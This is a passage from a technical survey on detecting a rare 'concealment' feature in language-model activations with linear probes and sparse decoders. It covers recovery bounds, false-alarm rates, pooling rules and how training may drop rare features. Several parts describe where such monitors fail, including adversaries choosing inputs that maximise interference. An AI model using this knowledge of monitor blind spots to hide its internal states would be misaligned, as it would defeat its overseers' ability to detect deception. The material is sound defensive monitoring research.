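Borobia and colleagues also tested 24 published SAE dictionaries and 16 published weight matrices from the layers of a language model. They treated each column as the direction of an on-or-off feature, with d between 576 and 4,096. Depending on the matrix, k between 13 and 45 was enough to guarantee that some feature could not be detected by any linear readout with a threshold. Random directions in the same dimensions needed 4 to 40 more active features to reach that point. At these dictionaries' normal values of k, the condition for guaranteed failure held for essentially every feature, even with random directions. Borobia and colleagues stress that this concerns the worst combination of active features, not typical use.

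### A given set instead of every set

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses the typical case. The set of k active features is fixed in advance, the feature directions are random vectors of length 1, and each readout points along its own feature's direction. Strengths can follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that does not depend on the directions. Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the true strengths with probability at least 1 − δ if

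d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This grows with k instead of k² because interference from different features partly cancels. The overlap of two random directions is typically about 1/√d and is as likely to be positive as negative. If all k overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to about k/√d, but with random signs the sum is typically about √(k/d). For k = 100 and d = 4,096, these sums are about 1.6 and 0.16. Vompa shows that any one reading is off by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k)), so the probability that at least one of the m readings is off by that much is at most m times this bound.

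With k = 100, m = 1,000,000, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires about 15,300 dimensions. With d = 4,096 and the same m, tolerance and chance of failure, it allows 26 active features. Reserving half the tolerance for noise quadruples the required d, because only half is left for interference.

The formula is somewhat conservative. Vompa also approximates the interference by a Gaussian variable, which lowers the figure from 15,300 to about 13,200. To test this approximation, Vompa simulated random dictionaries with k from 2 to 24, m from 512 to 4,096 and d from 64 to 512, running 40,000 trials for each combination. The measured failure rate approached the Gaussian estimate as failures became rare. The simulations are much smaller than the million-feature example, and they also assume random directions.

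The two theorems are compatible because Vompa's readouts succeed with high probability on a set chosen without looking at the directions, whereas Garg and colleagues require success on every set. The l1 thresholds for most sets and for all sets differ in the same way. With a 1% failure probability, up to 1% of sets can fail, averaged over random dictionaries. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million, so up to 10⁴⁴⁰ sets could fail without contradicting Vompa's result.

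To extend Vompa's argument to all these sets, one multiplies the failure probability by the number of sets, which replaces the logarithm in the formula, about 19, with about 1,037. For features active at strength 1, this raises the requirement from 15,300 to about 830,000 dimensions. The logarithm of the number of sets is of order k log(m/k), which adds the second factor of k and makes the requirement of order k² log(m/k).

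| Guarantee for k = 100 and m = 1,000,000 | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| l1 minimisation, most sets | about 1,300 |
| Linear readouts, every set | at least 9,700 necessary |
| Linear readouts, one given set | 15,300 enough |
| Linear readouts, every set, by counting sets | 830,000 enough |
| One dimension for each feature | 1,000,000 enough |
| Linear readouts, every set, by incoherent columns | 2,200,000 enough |

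The linear entries use a tolerance of 0.5, except for the 9,700 listed as necessary, which holds for any thresholds. The last row comes from the formula 4k² ln m/ε². At these sizes the incoherent dictionary needs more dimensions than there are features, so it is worse than no superposition. It helps only when k is much smaller. With d = 4,096, it guarantees correct readings for up to four active features.

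### Which guarantee a safety claim needs

A typical-case guarantee can support the claim that a monitor catches a dangerous state at some rate in ordinary use, but showing that the state cannot occur without an alarm requires a guarantee for every combination of features that an input could activate. People trying to evade a monitor can choose inputs that maximize the interference.

When d is below a worst-case bound, some readout must fail on some set, but the affected feature might concern punctuation rather than concealment. A network could also protect one feature completely by storing it at right angles to all the others. The bounds therefore rule out a guarantee that linear readouts work for every feature, but they don't show that a particular monitor will fail. Vompa's 1% is the chance of at least one error in a million readings. The next section calculates the error rate for a single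 feature, which is much smaller.

The typical-case guarantee, like the Donoho–Tanner curve, assumes that which features are active is unrelated to their directions. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. Each then strengthens the other's reading, which helps when both are present. But in a text about Christmas in July, the overlap could make "December" look partly active. A monitor could similarly misread which features are active when a familiar danger appears in an unfamiliar setting.

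### Subtracting the interference

Iterative decoders avoid much of this loss by estimating some of the feature strengths, subtracting their contribution from the activation, and reading the residual, x − Aẑ, where ẑ is the current estimate. If the estimate of a strong feature is correct, that feature no longer interferes with the readings of other features.

Take four features in three dimensions:

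- cooking: (1, 0, 0)
- malware: (0, 1, 0)
- French: (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- code: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Suppose cooking is active at strength 2 and malware at strength 1, so the activation is (2, 1, 0). Reading along each direction gives 2 for cooking, 1 for malware, 1.2 for French and 0.6 for code. If a decoder is given the correct number of active features, two, and keeps the two largest readings, it picks cooking and French and misses malware.

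**Matching pursuit** picks one feature at a time. It finds the largest reading, here 2 for cooking, and subtracts 2 × (1, 0, 0). The residual is (0, 1, 0), which gives readings of 1 for malware, 0.6 for code and 0 for the others. The method then picks malware and subtracts it, leaving a residual of zero, so it has found both features and their strengths. A common variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, also refits the strengths of all chosen features after each pick.

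This approach can go wrong when several active features interfere with the same inactive one. When cooking and code are both active at strength 1, French has the largest reading, 1.24. Matching pursuit picks French and then, after the subtraction, malware, so a monitor would raise a false alarm. Nor can l1 minimisation single out the true answer, because strengths of 0.4 for cooking, 0.6 for malware and 1 for French produce the same activation and have the same l1 norm.

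**Iterative hard thresholding** revises all strengths in each round and can discard a wrong choice. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, analyse the update

ẑ ← Hₖ(ẑ + Aᵀ(x − Aẑ)),

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, so Aᵀ(x − Aẑ) lists the residual's readings along all feature directions. Hₖ keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Starting from zero with k = 2, the method proceeds as follows on the original activation (2, 1, 0):

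| Estimate after | Cooking | Malware | French | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1.28 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Round 1 makes the same mistake as the one-step decoder. Its estimate leaves a residual of (−0.72, 1, −0.96), which gives readings of −1.2 for French and 1 for malware. Round 2 adds these readings to the estimate, removing French and introducing malware. Round 3 then corrects the strength of cooking.

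Blumensath and Davies prove that the part of the error that does not come from noise at least halves in each round. If the signal is 100 times as large as the noise, seven rounds bring the total error to within five times the noise. The proof requires a strong form of the restricted isometry property. Among vectors with at most 3k active features, the smallest factor by which A scales the squared length must be more than 7/8 of the largest. For a typical set of 300 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the ratio is about one third. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for k = 100 at this width, although the method may still work.

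**FISTA** (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) solves the Lasso problem from the previous section. Each iteration also adds a multiple of the residual's readings to the current estimate, but then it shrinks the strengths by soft thresholding instead of keeping a fixed number of features. FISTA converges faster by extrapolating from the last two estimates. In the example, with step size ½ and λ = 0.1, the first step gives cooking 0.95, malware 0.45, French 0.55 and code 0.25. Later steps remove the two false features, and the estimates settle at 1.9 for cooking and 0.9 for malware. The l1 penalty causes the remaining error of 0.1 in each. Unlike the other two methods, FISTA doesn't require k, but someone has to choose λ.

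Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well FISTA and linear probes could decide whether one feature's strength was above 0.5, using artificial activations with a known dictionary. They tested both on combinations of active features withheld from training. FISTA was about 97% accurate at every size they tried, from m = 50 to m = 10,000, but this result depends on FISTA being given the true dictionary. Linear probes were about 83% accurate for m up to 500. A probe can learn to cancel the interference in its training data, but new combinations interfere differently. FISTA solves each case separately, so it does not depend on which combinations were common.

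### What iteration costs

For d = 4,096, a linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications per token. Reading a million directions once takes about 4.1 billion, the same as running the encoder of an SAE with a million features. Every round of matching pursuit or iterative hard thresholding repeats this step. Subtracting the current estimate adds few multiplications because it involves at most k directions.

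To find 100 active features, matching pursuit needs at least 100 rounds, or about 410 billion multiplications per token. A language model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion per token, so the decoder would need about 50 times as much computation as the model. FISTA would need about as much as matching pursuit if it ran for 50 iterations, the number Vompa used in one experiment. Its intermediate estimates can have many nonzero entries, so both matrix multiplications in each iteration can require many operations. Seven rounds of iterative hard thresholding would take about 29 billion multiplications.

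Smaller dictionaries require proportionally less computation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with 16,384 learned directions on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Some researchers have built a fixed number of iterations of this kind into SAEs, and a later section describes the results.

How much a linear probe is likely to miss depends partly on how the language model uses its own features. Elhage and colleagues observed that each neuron in the next layer applies a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, so it can select a feature in a single step only if that feature is linearly accessible. This creates pressure during training to keep frequently used features linearly accessible, which would also help probes. But a transformer has many layers, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of the kind described here. A model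 could therefore store and use features that no single linear readout recovers. Vompa considers it unknown to what extent language models do this.

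## Detecting one rare feature among many active ones

A monitor for concealment needs the strength of only one of the m features. It reads one number per token and tests whether that number is higher than the other active features alone would produce. This signal-detection problem can be solved in settings where a linear readout of the whole code fails.

### Signal plus interference

Suppose the feature directions are random vectors of length 1, and a probe reads the monitored feature along its own direction a. Engineers call such a readout a matched filter. If the feature has strength s, the reading is

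a·x = s + Σ zⱼ(a·aⱼ) + a·e,

where the sum runs over the other active features. The dot product of a with a random direction has mean 0 and variance 1/d, because the squared components of a unit vector along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis gets more than its share on average. The contributions are independent, so their variances add, and the interference has variance Σ zⱼ²/d. If k other features are active at strength 1, the standard deviation is √(k/d). Vompa derives the same variance and notes that the variance of the noise term simply adds to it.

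For d = 4,096 and k = 100, the standard deviation is 10/64, or 0.156. All figures for this example are original calculations from the model, not measurements or published results. They treat the interference as Gaussian and leave out noise unless stated.

An alarm threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so interference alone exceeds it with probability 0.0007, which is the probe's per-token FPR. This rate does not depend on the number of stored features. That number matters only to a decoder that has to get every feature right. With a million features, about 690 inactive ones read above 0.5 on every token, so reading the whole code in one step fails on every token, while a single probe is right on 99.93% of harmless tokens. In Vompa's formula, requiring one accurate reading instead of a million replaces ln(2m/δ) with ln(2/δ). With a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure,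 this reduces the required d from 15,300 to about 4,240.

The directions in a trained model's dictionary are fixed, so its readings vary because different features are active on different tokens. The calculation still applies if the active features are a random sample of all m, since the overlaps of direction a with a million random directions have variance 1/d. Unequal strengths matter more, because one feature of strength 10 contributes as much variance as 100 features of strength 1. A few very strong features can therefore dominate the interference even when k is small.

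### Choosing the alarm threshold

A per-token FPR of one in a million requires a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, or 0.74. When the monitored feature is active at s = 1, the reading exceeds this threshold 95% of the time. At s = 0.5 it does so only 6% of the time. In general, the detection rate is

D = Φ(s√(d/k) − q),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and q is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the chosen FPR. Davenport, Boufounos and colleagues (2010), in *Signal Processing With Compressive Measurements*, obtain a formula of the same form for detecting a known signal in Gaussian noise from random measurements, without reconstructing the signal. They also show that at a fixed FPR the detection rate approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of measurements grows.

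These results depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption because the threshold lies far out in the tail. Vompa's proven bound on the interference gives a per-token false-positive rate of at most 0.006 at a threshold of 0.5, almost nine times the Gaussian estimate. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million with that bound requires a threshold of 0.82, which lowers the detection rate at s = 1 from 95% to 87%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the probe's direction has a larger effect, lowering the detection rate to 74% at one false alarm in a million tokens.

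### Gradual and abrupt failure

The probe gets steadily worse as k grows, without suddenly failing at any point. The table compares it with l1 minimisation using the exact dictionary, with no noise, m = 1,000,000 and strengths of either sign.

| Active features k | Standard deviation of interference | Probe's detection rate at s = 1, per-token FPR of one in a million | Recovery of all strengths by l1 minimisation |
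|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.110 | above 99.9% | succeeds |
| 100 | 0.156 | 95% | succeeds |
| 200 | 0.221 | 41% | succeeds |
| 400 | 0.313 | 6% | fails |

Between k = 360 and k = 385, l1 minimisation goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing, while the probe's detection rate falls only from 8.4% to 6.8%. The probe's performance declines more gradually, but even at k = 200 it misses most cases that l1 minimisation would recover exactly.

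The difference comes from feedback in iterative decoding, where errors left after one round cause the interference in the next. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) studies an iterative decoder that uses soft thresholding. The decoder's first readings contain the same interference as the probe's.

In the example with k = 100, a soft threshold of 3.3 standard deviations leaves 32% of the squared error after each round. The standard deviation of the interference falls from 0.156 to 0.089, then to 0.050, and continues towards zero. With k = 400, small errors grow by about 6% per round even with the best threshold, so the error can never reach zero. A small change in k determines whether errors shrink or grow, and many rounds amplify that difference into complete success or failure. A probe takes only one reading, so this amplification does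 not occur.

In simulations with 1,000 features and 1,000 rounds, Donoho and colleagues found that this decoder starts to fail at the same k as l1 minimisation. The decoder's residual includes a correction term, without which iterative thresholding fails at smaller k.

Detecting one component can also take fewer dimensions than recovering the whole signal. Duarte, Davenport and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Signal Detection from Incoherent Projections*, hid a chirp, a short tone of changing pitch, among strong pure tones. The chirp was a sum of 5 dictionary elements and the interference a sum of 6. They ran matching pursuit for only 15 rounds and checked whether any chirp element had a large coefficient. Reliable detection took about 50 random measurements, while reconstruction took about 150.

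With more than 50 measurements, even interference 1,000 times the chirp's amplitude hardly affected detection. This is because matching pursuit subtracts the strong tones before it looks for the weak chirp. A fixed probe does not do this, so it would not have the same robustness. The chirp was present in half of all trials, so a low total error does not show that the method could detect a rare signal.

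### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the state occurs. If π is its base rate, D the detection rate and p the FPR, all per token, Bayes' rule gives

P(state | alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)p).

Suppose concealment occurs on one token in a million, always at s = 1. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and an FPR of one in a million produces 0.95 true alarms and 1 false alarm per million tokens, so about half of its alarms are correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 detects nearly every case but produces about 690 false alarms for each true one. If concealment is active only at s = 0.5, the monitor with the stricter threshold detects 6% of cases, and about 6% of its alarms are correct.

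People tend to overlook π when they judge a test, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives an early example from computer security, a small network that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces this only to 58%, but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 with detection still perfect reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limit such a system. Several detectors of the time had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times too high for this scenario.

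Axelsson also argues, citing research on operators in power stations and factories, that an operator would probably learn to ignore a system whose alarms are wrong half the time. By that standard, the 95% monitor in the example is already poor. If a language model checked each alarm, the monitor could raise more false alarms and still be useful. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe would flag only 0.07% of harmless tokens, but the language model would have to find one real case among about 690 alarms and avoid making the same mistakes as the probe.

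In the idealised model, a monitor can handle a low base rate with little loss of detection. Lowering the per-token FPR from one in a million to one in ten million raises the threshold from 0.74 to 0.81. About 90% of alarms are then correct, and the detection rate at s = 1 falls from 95% to 88%. A Gaussian tail falls off so fast that a small increase in the threshold removes most of the false alarms. Real harmless text may produce far more extreme readings than the model predicts, in which case the same increase would remove a smaller share of the false alarms.

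*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. By Bayes' rule, one alarm at a threshold of 0.5 multiplies the odds of concealment by about 1,450, which raises the probability from a base rate of one in a million to 0.15%. A second, independent alarm on a later token multiplies the odds by 1,450 again and raises the probability to 68%. The second alarm adds this much only if the state lasts long enough to trigger both alarms and the interference changes between them.

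### How false alarms add up

A long text gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. If p is the per-token FPR and errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a detection threshold of 0.5, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is about 50%. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million per token, the chance is 0.1% over 1,000 tokens, but 9.5% over an agent's session of 100,000 tokens.

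Neighbouring tokens usually share many active features, so their interference is not independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the probability of a false alarm in a text of n tokens lies between p, the probability for a single token, and np (or 1, if np is larger), whatever the dependence. For the 1,000-token text, this range is 0.07% to 69%. If the interference stays the same for 20 tokens at a time and is then redrawn independently, the text has 50 independent chances of a false alarm instead of 1,000, and the probability of at least one is 3.4%. The expected number of falsely flagged tokens is still 0.69, but they occur in runs of 20 in a few texts instead of being scattered over many.

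Dependence also reduces the number of chances to detect a real case. If interference is independent across tokens, a state at s = 0.5 that lasts for 20 tokens has a 71% chance of crossing the 0.74 threshold at least once, although the chance on each token is only 6%. If the interference stays fixed for all 20 tokens, the overall chance remains 6%.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid estimating this dependence by setting the threshold on whole sequences. Their monitor raises an alarm if the score on any step crosses the threshold, and they count at most one false alarm per safe sequence. Only the most suspicious score in each sequence matters, and it already reflects any dependence between steps. The guarantee requires the calibration sequences to come from the same distribution as the sequences being monitored.

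The same approach works for larger units. An agent may try a task several times, and if a person reviews whole tasks, Gao takes the highest score over all of a task's harmless attempts. Gao shows that certifying an FPR of α with confidence 1 − δ requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) independent harmless units. At 95% confidence, that is 59 units for an FPR of 5%, about 3,000 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million. No threshold can be certified with fewer units, and meeting the minimum doesn't show how many dangerous cases a threshold would catch.

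### Averaging over tokens

Averaging the readings of n tokens reduces the standard deviation of independent interference by a factor of √n, while the signal from a state active at strength s on all of them stays at s. In the example, an average over 16 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.039, so a state of strength 0.25 that lasts for all 16 is as easy to detect as a state of strength 1 on a single token.

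If the state is active on only one of the n tokens, averaging divides the signal by n but the interference by only √n. With n = 16 and the average's FPR set to one in a million, the 95% detection rate at s = 1 falls to 0.08%. More generally, if the state is active on r of n tokens, averaging multiplies the signal-to-interference ratio by r/√n. Averaging therefore improves the ratio only if the state is active on more than √n tokens, which is 4 of 16 or about 32 of 1,000.

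The next table gives detection rates for three pooling rules on texts of 1,000 tokens, with k = 100, d = 4,096 and independent interference. Each threshold keeps the false-positive rate per text to at most 0.1%.

| Pooling rule | One token at s = 1 | 16 consecutive tokens at s = 0.5 | All 1,000 tokens at s = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token | 95% | 63% | 0.3% |
| Highest 16-token average | below 2% | nearly 100% | below 4% |
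| Average over the text | 0.2% | 7% | 99.9% |

Each rule works best for signals of a particular duration, so choosing one requires guessing how long the dangerous state lasts. An exponential moving average is a compromise, in which the score after each token is α times the new reading plus 1 − α times the previous score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests this rule with α = ½ and uses the highest score in the text. In the model, this averaging reduces the interference to 58% of its original size and a one-token signal to 50%, but leaves a lasting signal unchanged. At an FPR of one in a million per score, the rule detects 79% of one-token signals at s = 1 and the same share of lasting signals at s = 0.5.

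How much averaging helps depends on what the other features do in the meantime. If the interference on any two tokens has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(k/d) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging over more tokens does not shrink the part proportional to ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the standard deviation cannot fall below half its single-token value. An average over 16 tokens then detects a lasting state of strength 0.5 with probability 87%, instead of nearly 100%. The worst case is interference from the subject of the text, such as laboratory vocabulary in a biologist's harmless conversation, because it lasts for the whole conversation.

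He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes often raise false alarms in response to a few technical terms in harmless text. They trained a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, with a penalty for uneven scores in harmless text. It detected more harmful exchanges at a 1% false-positive rate than earlier probes. However, the eight windows can overlap, which makes them weaker evidence. Windows start at every token, so a single token belongs to 16 of them, and one very high reading can raise all eight scores.

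### Reweighting the probe

If C is the covariance matrix of the interference and noise, the linear readout with the highest ratio of signal to interference has weights proportional to C⁻¹a instead of a. It gives less weight to directions in which harmless activations vary a lot.

If all features are equally frequent and their directions are random, reweighting helps little when m is much larger than d, because the interference is then almost equally strong in every direction. Reweighting multiplies the squared ratio of signal to interference by about 1/(1 − d/m). For d = 4,096, the squared ratio increases by 0.4% when m = 1,000,000 and doubles when m = 8,192. Davenport and colleagues observed the same pattern when they estimated the average of a signal from random measurements. Their reweighted estimator was noticeably better than the plain one only when they took many measurements.

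Reweighting helps much more when a few common, strong features cause most of the interference. Suppose a "code" feature is active on half of all tokens at strength 4, and its direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the concealment direction, about six times the typical overlap of random directions. It then adds 0.4 to the probe's reading whenever code is present. At the threshold of 0.74, the per-token false-positive rate on code rises from one in a million to 1.4%. Raising the threshold to 1.14 would bring the rate on code back to one in a million, but the detection rate on other text would drop to 18%.

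The reweighted probe instead subtracts almost exactly a tenth of the code direction from its weights, which makes it nearly perpendicular to that direction. This removes the extra 0.4. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the probe's detection rate is 94.7%, compared with 95.0% if the code feature did not exist. Estimating C requires a large sample of ordinary activations but no examples of concealment. The direction a is harder to obtain, and a later section explains how to estimate it from a few examples.

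But a covariance matrix describes typical variation, while a very low FPR depends on the most extreme harmless readings. Suppose a harmless feature is active on one token in 100,000, also at strength 4, and has an overlap of 0.2 with the probe. It adds 0.8 to the reading and sets off the alarm on 64% of the tokens where it is active. This produces 6.4 false alarms per million tokens, over six times as many as all other interference combined. But the feature is so rare that it hardly changes C, so reweighting removes less than 1% of its overlap with the probe.

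## Whether the model gives a rare feature room at all

The detection rates in the previous section assume that the activation contains a term for concealment, with a direction of length 1. Training may not produce such a term, because a layer has limited width and the network may reach a lower training loss by using it for other features.

This transition differs from the recovery threshold because it concerns how training changes the dictionary, while the threshold describes a decoder applied to a fixed one. If a feature's column shrinks to zero, the feature is missing from the activation on every input, however few other features are active. No decoder for that layer can then detect it, except by inferring it from other features.

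### Three outcomes in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied this transition in a very small network. Its input is a list z of m feature strengths, each of which is zero with a set probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to d numbers, x = Wz, and reconstructs it as ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b). Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the average of

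Σ Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs. After training, a feature may have a dimension to itself, share dimensions with others in superposition, or have a column of length near zero, which means that the network has dropped it.

To map these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the base rate of both from 100% to 1%. Their phase diagram has three regions with sharp borders. When both features are common, the network uses the whole dimension for the more important one. When both are infrequent, it stores them in opposite directions, at 1 and −1.

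A short calculation shows where one border comes from. Let both features have base rate p, and let the second have importance I of at most 1. Dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4), even with the best constant guess in its place. Storing the two in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, at a cost of p²(1 + I)/6. Sharing is therefore better when

p < 2I / (1 + 2.5I).

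This limit is 57% for equally important features and 16% if the second is a tenth as important as the first. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the border because the losses of two different arrangements cross there.

The calculation compares only a few candidate arrangements, a limitation Shi and colleagues point out in the original analysis. The trained networks show only the arrangements that training reached. Shi and colleagues also mention another regime, in a version without offsets, where two common features end up with nearly the same direction even though they are independent.

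### One rare feature among common ones

The phase diagram varies both base rates together, so it doesn't show what happens when one feature is much rarer than the rest, which is the case that matters for monitoring. When two features share a dimension in opposite directions, the rarity of one hardly affects whether the model should store it. If the second feature is active half as often, storing it helps half as much, but it also collides with the first feature half as often.

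This balance fails when there are more than two features per dimension, because some directions must then overlap positively. Common features produce false readings of the rare one when it is absent, and the loss from these errors does not fall with the rare feature's own base rate. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and the directions formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved towards it, and below some base rate its direction collapsed to zero. The other four then formed two opposite pairs.

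The collapse is abrupt because the network uses the same matrix to store features and to read them. Halving the length of a direction cuts the feature's own reading to a quarter but the interference only to a half. Shortening a direction slightly therefore makes it worse, so the feature cannot fade out gradually. Language models can use different weights for writing and reading, so they might store a rare feature weakly instead of dropping it.

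The running example, with d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a feature is either off or active at strength 1, the interference is Gaussian with variance k/d, and a ReLU readout uses the best threshold and scale for that feature. Dropping the feature causes some squared error, and the table shows how much of that error this readout would remove. These are original calculations that leave out any effect on other features.

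| Active features k | Feature with average base rate | Feature with a base rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 75% |
| 200 | 59% | 22% |

The rare feature does worse because its readout needs a higher threshold to stay at zero on the 999,999 tokens without it, which also removes more of the true signal. The required threshold grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/base rate, so at k = 100 a feature 100 times rarer than average is still well worth storing.

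However, the reduction in training loss also depends on how often the feature occurs. At k = 100, storing the rare feature lowers the loss by less than a hundredth as much as storing an average one, if both are equally important. Other pressures in training can easily outweigh such a small gain. One is weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* varied weight decay in toy networks with 1,000 features whose base rates were proportional to 1/rank. With strong weight decay, the networks kept roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mainly the most frequent ones. With weak or negative weight decay, they kept nearly all 1,000, but the rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps.

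A monitor would detect a feature much less often if its direction were short. Halving the direction's length has the same effect on a probe as halving the strength s, which in the previous section's example reduced detection from 95% to 6% at one false alarm per million tokens.

### From partial to full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied how the whole set of features changes as the layer gets wider. They used the same toy model with 10,000 features of equal importance and equal base rate, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow networks the features split into a stored group, whose directions had similar lengths, and a group whose directions had lengths near zero, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width grew, more features joined the stored group until none were left out. The number of stored features always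 exceeded the number of dimensions.

The width at which a network starts to store the last features grows like k ln(m/k), where k is now the average number of active features. Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing the error from dropping a feature, which does not depend on width, with the interference from storing it, which shrinks as the network gets wider. For their networks, the formula gives about 265 dimensions, but it leaves out a constant factor.

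Apart from that factor, this is the same expression as for sparse recovery, which makes the two transitions easy to confuse. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses decoding with the same ReLU readout. With a suitable fixed dictionary and randomly chosen on-or-off features, the readout identifies the active set with high probability for k up to order d/log m. In both problems, interference grows with k/d, and a threshold has to keep it from activating the many inactive features.

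Guo and colleagues also tried unequal base rates. The network then added features in order of frequency, with the rarest last, and had to be wider to represent them all. In the case they report in most detail, the most common of the 10,000 features was only about six times as frequent as the rarest, so the experiment is weak evidence about a feature 100 times rarer than average. Frequent features took up more of the space and suffered less interference, but their directions were slightly shorter, whereas *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* found them longer with a different training rule. The length of a direction alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a network represents a feature.

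Some measurements on language models are consistent with full representation. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* examined the output layers of four open model families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that they represent all tokens in superposition, with squared overlaps that shrink roughly as 1/d. But a model has to be able to output every token, however rare, and training imposes no similar requirement for an internal state like concealment.

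In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained students of various widths to imitate Pythia-410M, a small language model with 1,024 dimensions. Using an SAE and a capacity formula, they predicted that a student with 128 dimensions would lose about 25,000 of the teacher's 28,700 features. Yet linear probes for six broad properties worked almost as well on the student as on the teacher. Accuracy for French text fell only from 99.4% to 98.9%. Sarkar and Deka suggest that hundreds of finer features support each broad property and that enough of them survive. They did not check which individual features disappeared, and none of the six properties was rare.

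### Too few examples instead of too little room

A feature can also be poorly represented because it has not yet appeared often enough in training. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this while reproducing the toy phase diagram. One set of networks had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition when each was inactive 95% of the time, and about 82% when each was inactive 99% of the time. With 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension.

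Bal's explanation is that infrequent features appear in few training batches, so their directions improve slowly. All features in these networks were infrequent, but the same argument applies to a single rare feature, which may be far from its final state when the rest of the network has settled. Its progress also may not be smooth, since Elhage and colleagues saw individual features jump between arrangements during training, with sudden drops in the loss.

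Bal also found that the usual measure can err in the opposite direction, making features look dropped when the model does represent them. With 160 features in 20 dimensions, each inactive 99% of the time, the measure came to only 0.08 of a dimension for every feature, but the features' directions had an average squared length of 1.40. Each feature was clearly present and overlapped slightly with many others.

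The most direct evidence on frequency for language models comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* by Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025). They tested whether one linear map could replace the model's own computation of the answer for each of 25 factual relations, such as a country and its largest city. Such a map consistently worked once the two terms of a relation had appeared together in the pretraining data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this count mattered more than how far training had progressed. The correlation between the count and the quality of the map was 0.82.

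Given these numbers, a low base rate may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In two trillion tokens of training text, roughly the amount used for OLMo-7B, a state with a base rate of one in a million would occur about two million times. The comparison is loose because a factual relation is not a single feature and the study is correlational. It also applies better to people's lies, which are common in training text, than to states that arise only when a model works as an agent, for which there may be much less training data.

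A model can learn rare items poorly without missing them entirely. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that language models are much less accurate on rare words than on common ones, but still better than chance on words that occurred only once in training. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that models trained with the optimiser Muon learn rare classes better than those trained with the widely used Adam, so the choice of optimiser can change how a model represents features with the same base rate.

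### Weak features under adversarial training

Importance and strength can determine whether a network stores a feature, even when base rates are equal. Bal trained networks with eight dimensions on 32 equally frequent features, each 10% less important than the one before. The networks dropped the ten least important features and stored the other 22 well.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested the effect of adversarial training, in which half of the training objective comes from inputs altered to increase the error. The networks had 20 dimensions and 100 features, of which 30 were strong (values up to 6) and 70 were weak (values up to 0.2). All features in a run had the same base rate, which ranged from 10% to 22% across runs. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every base rate, whereas ordinary training dropped none at base rates of 10%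 and 12%.

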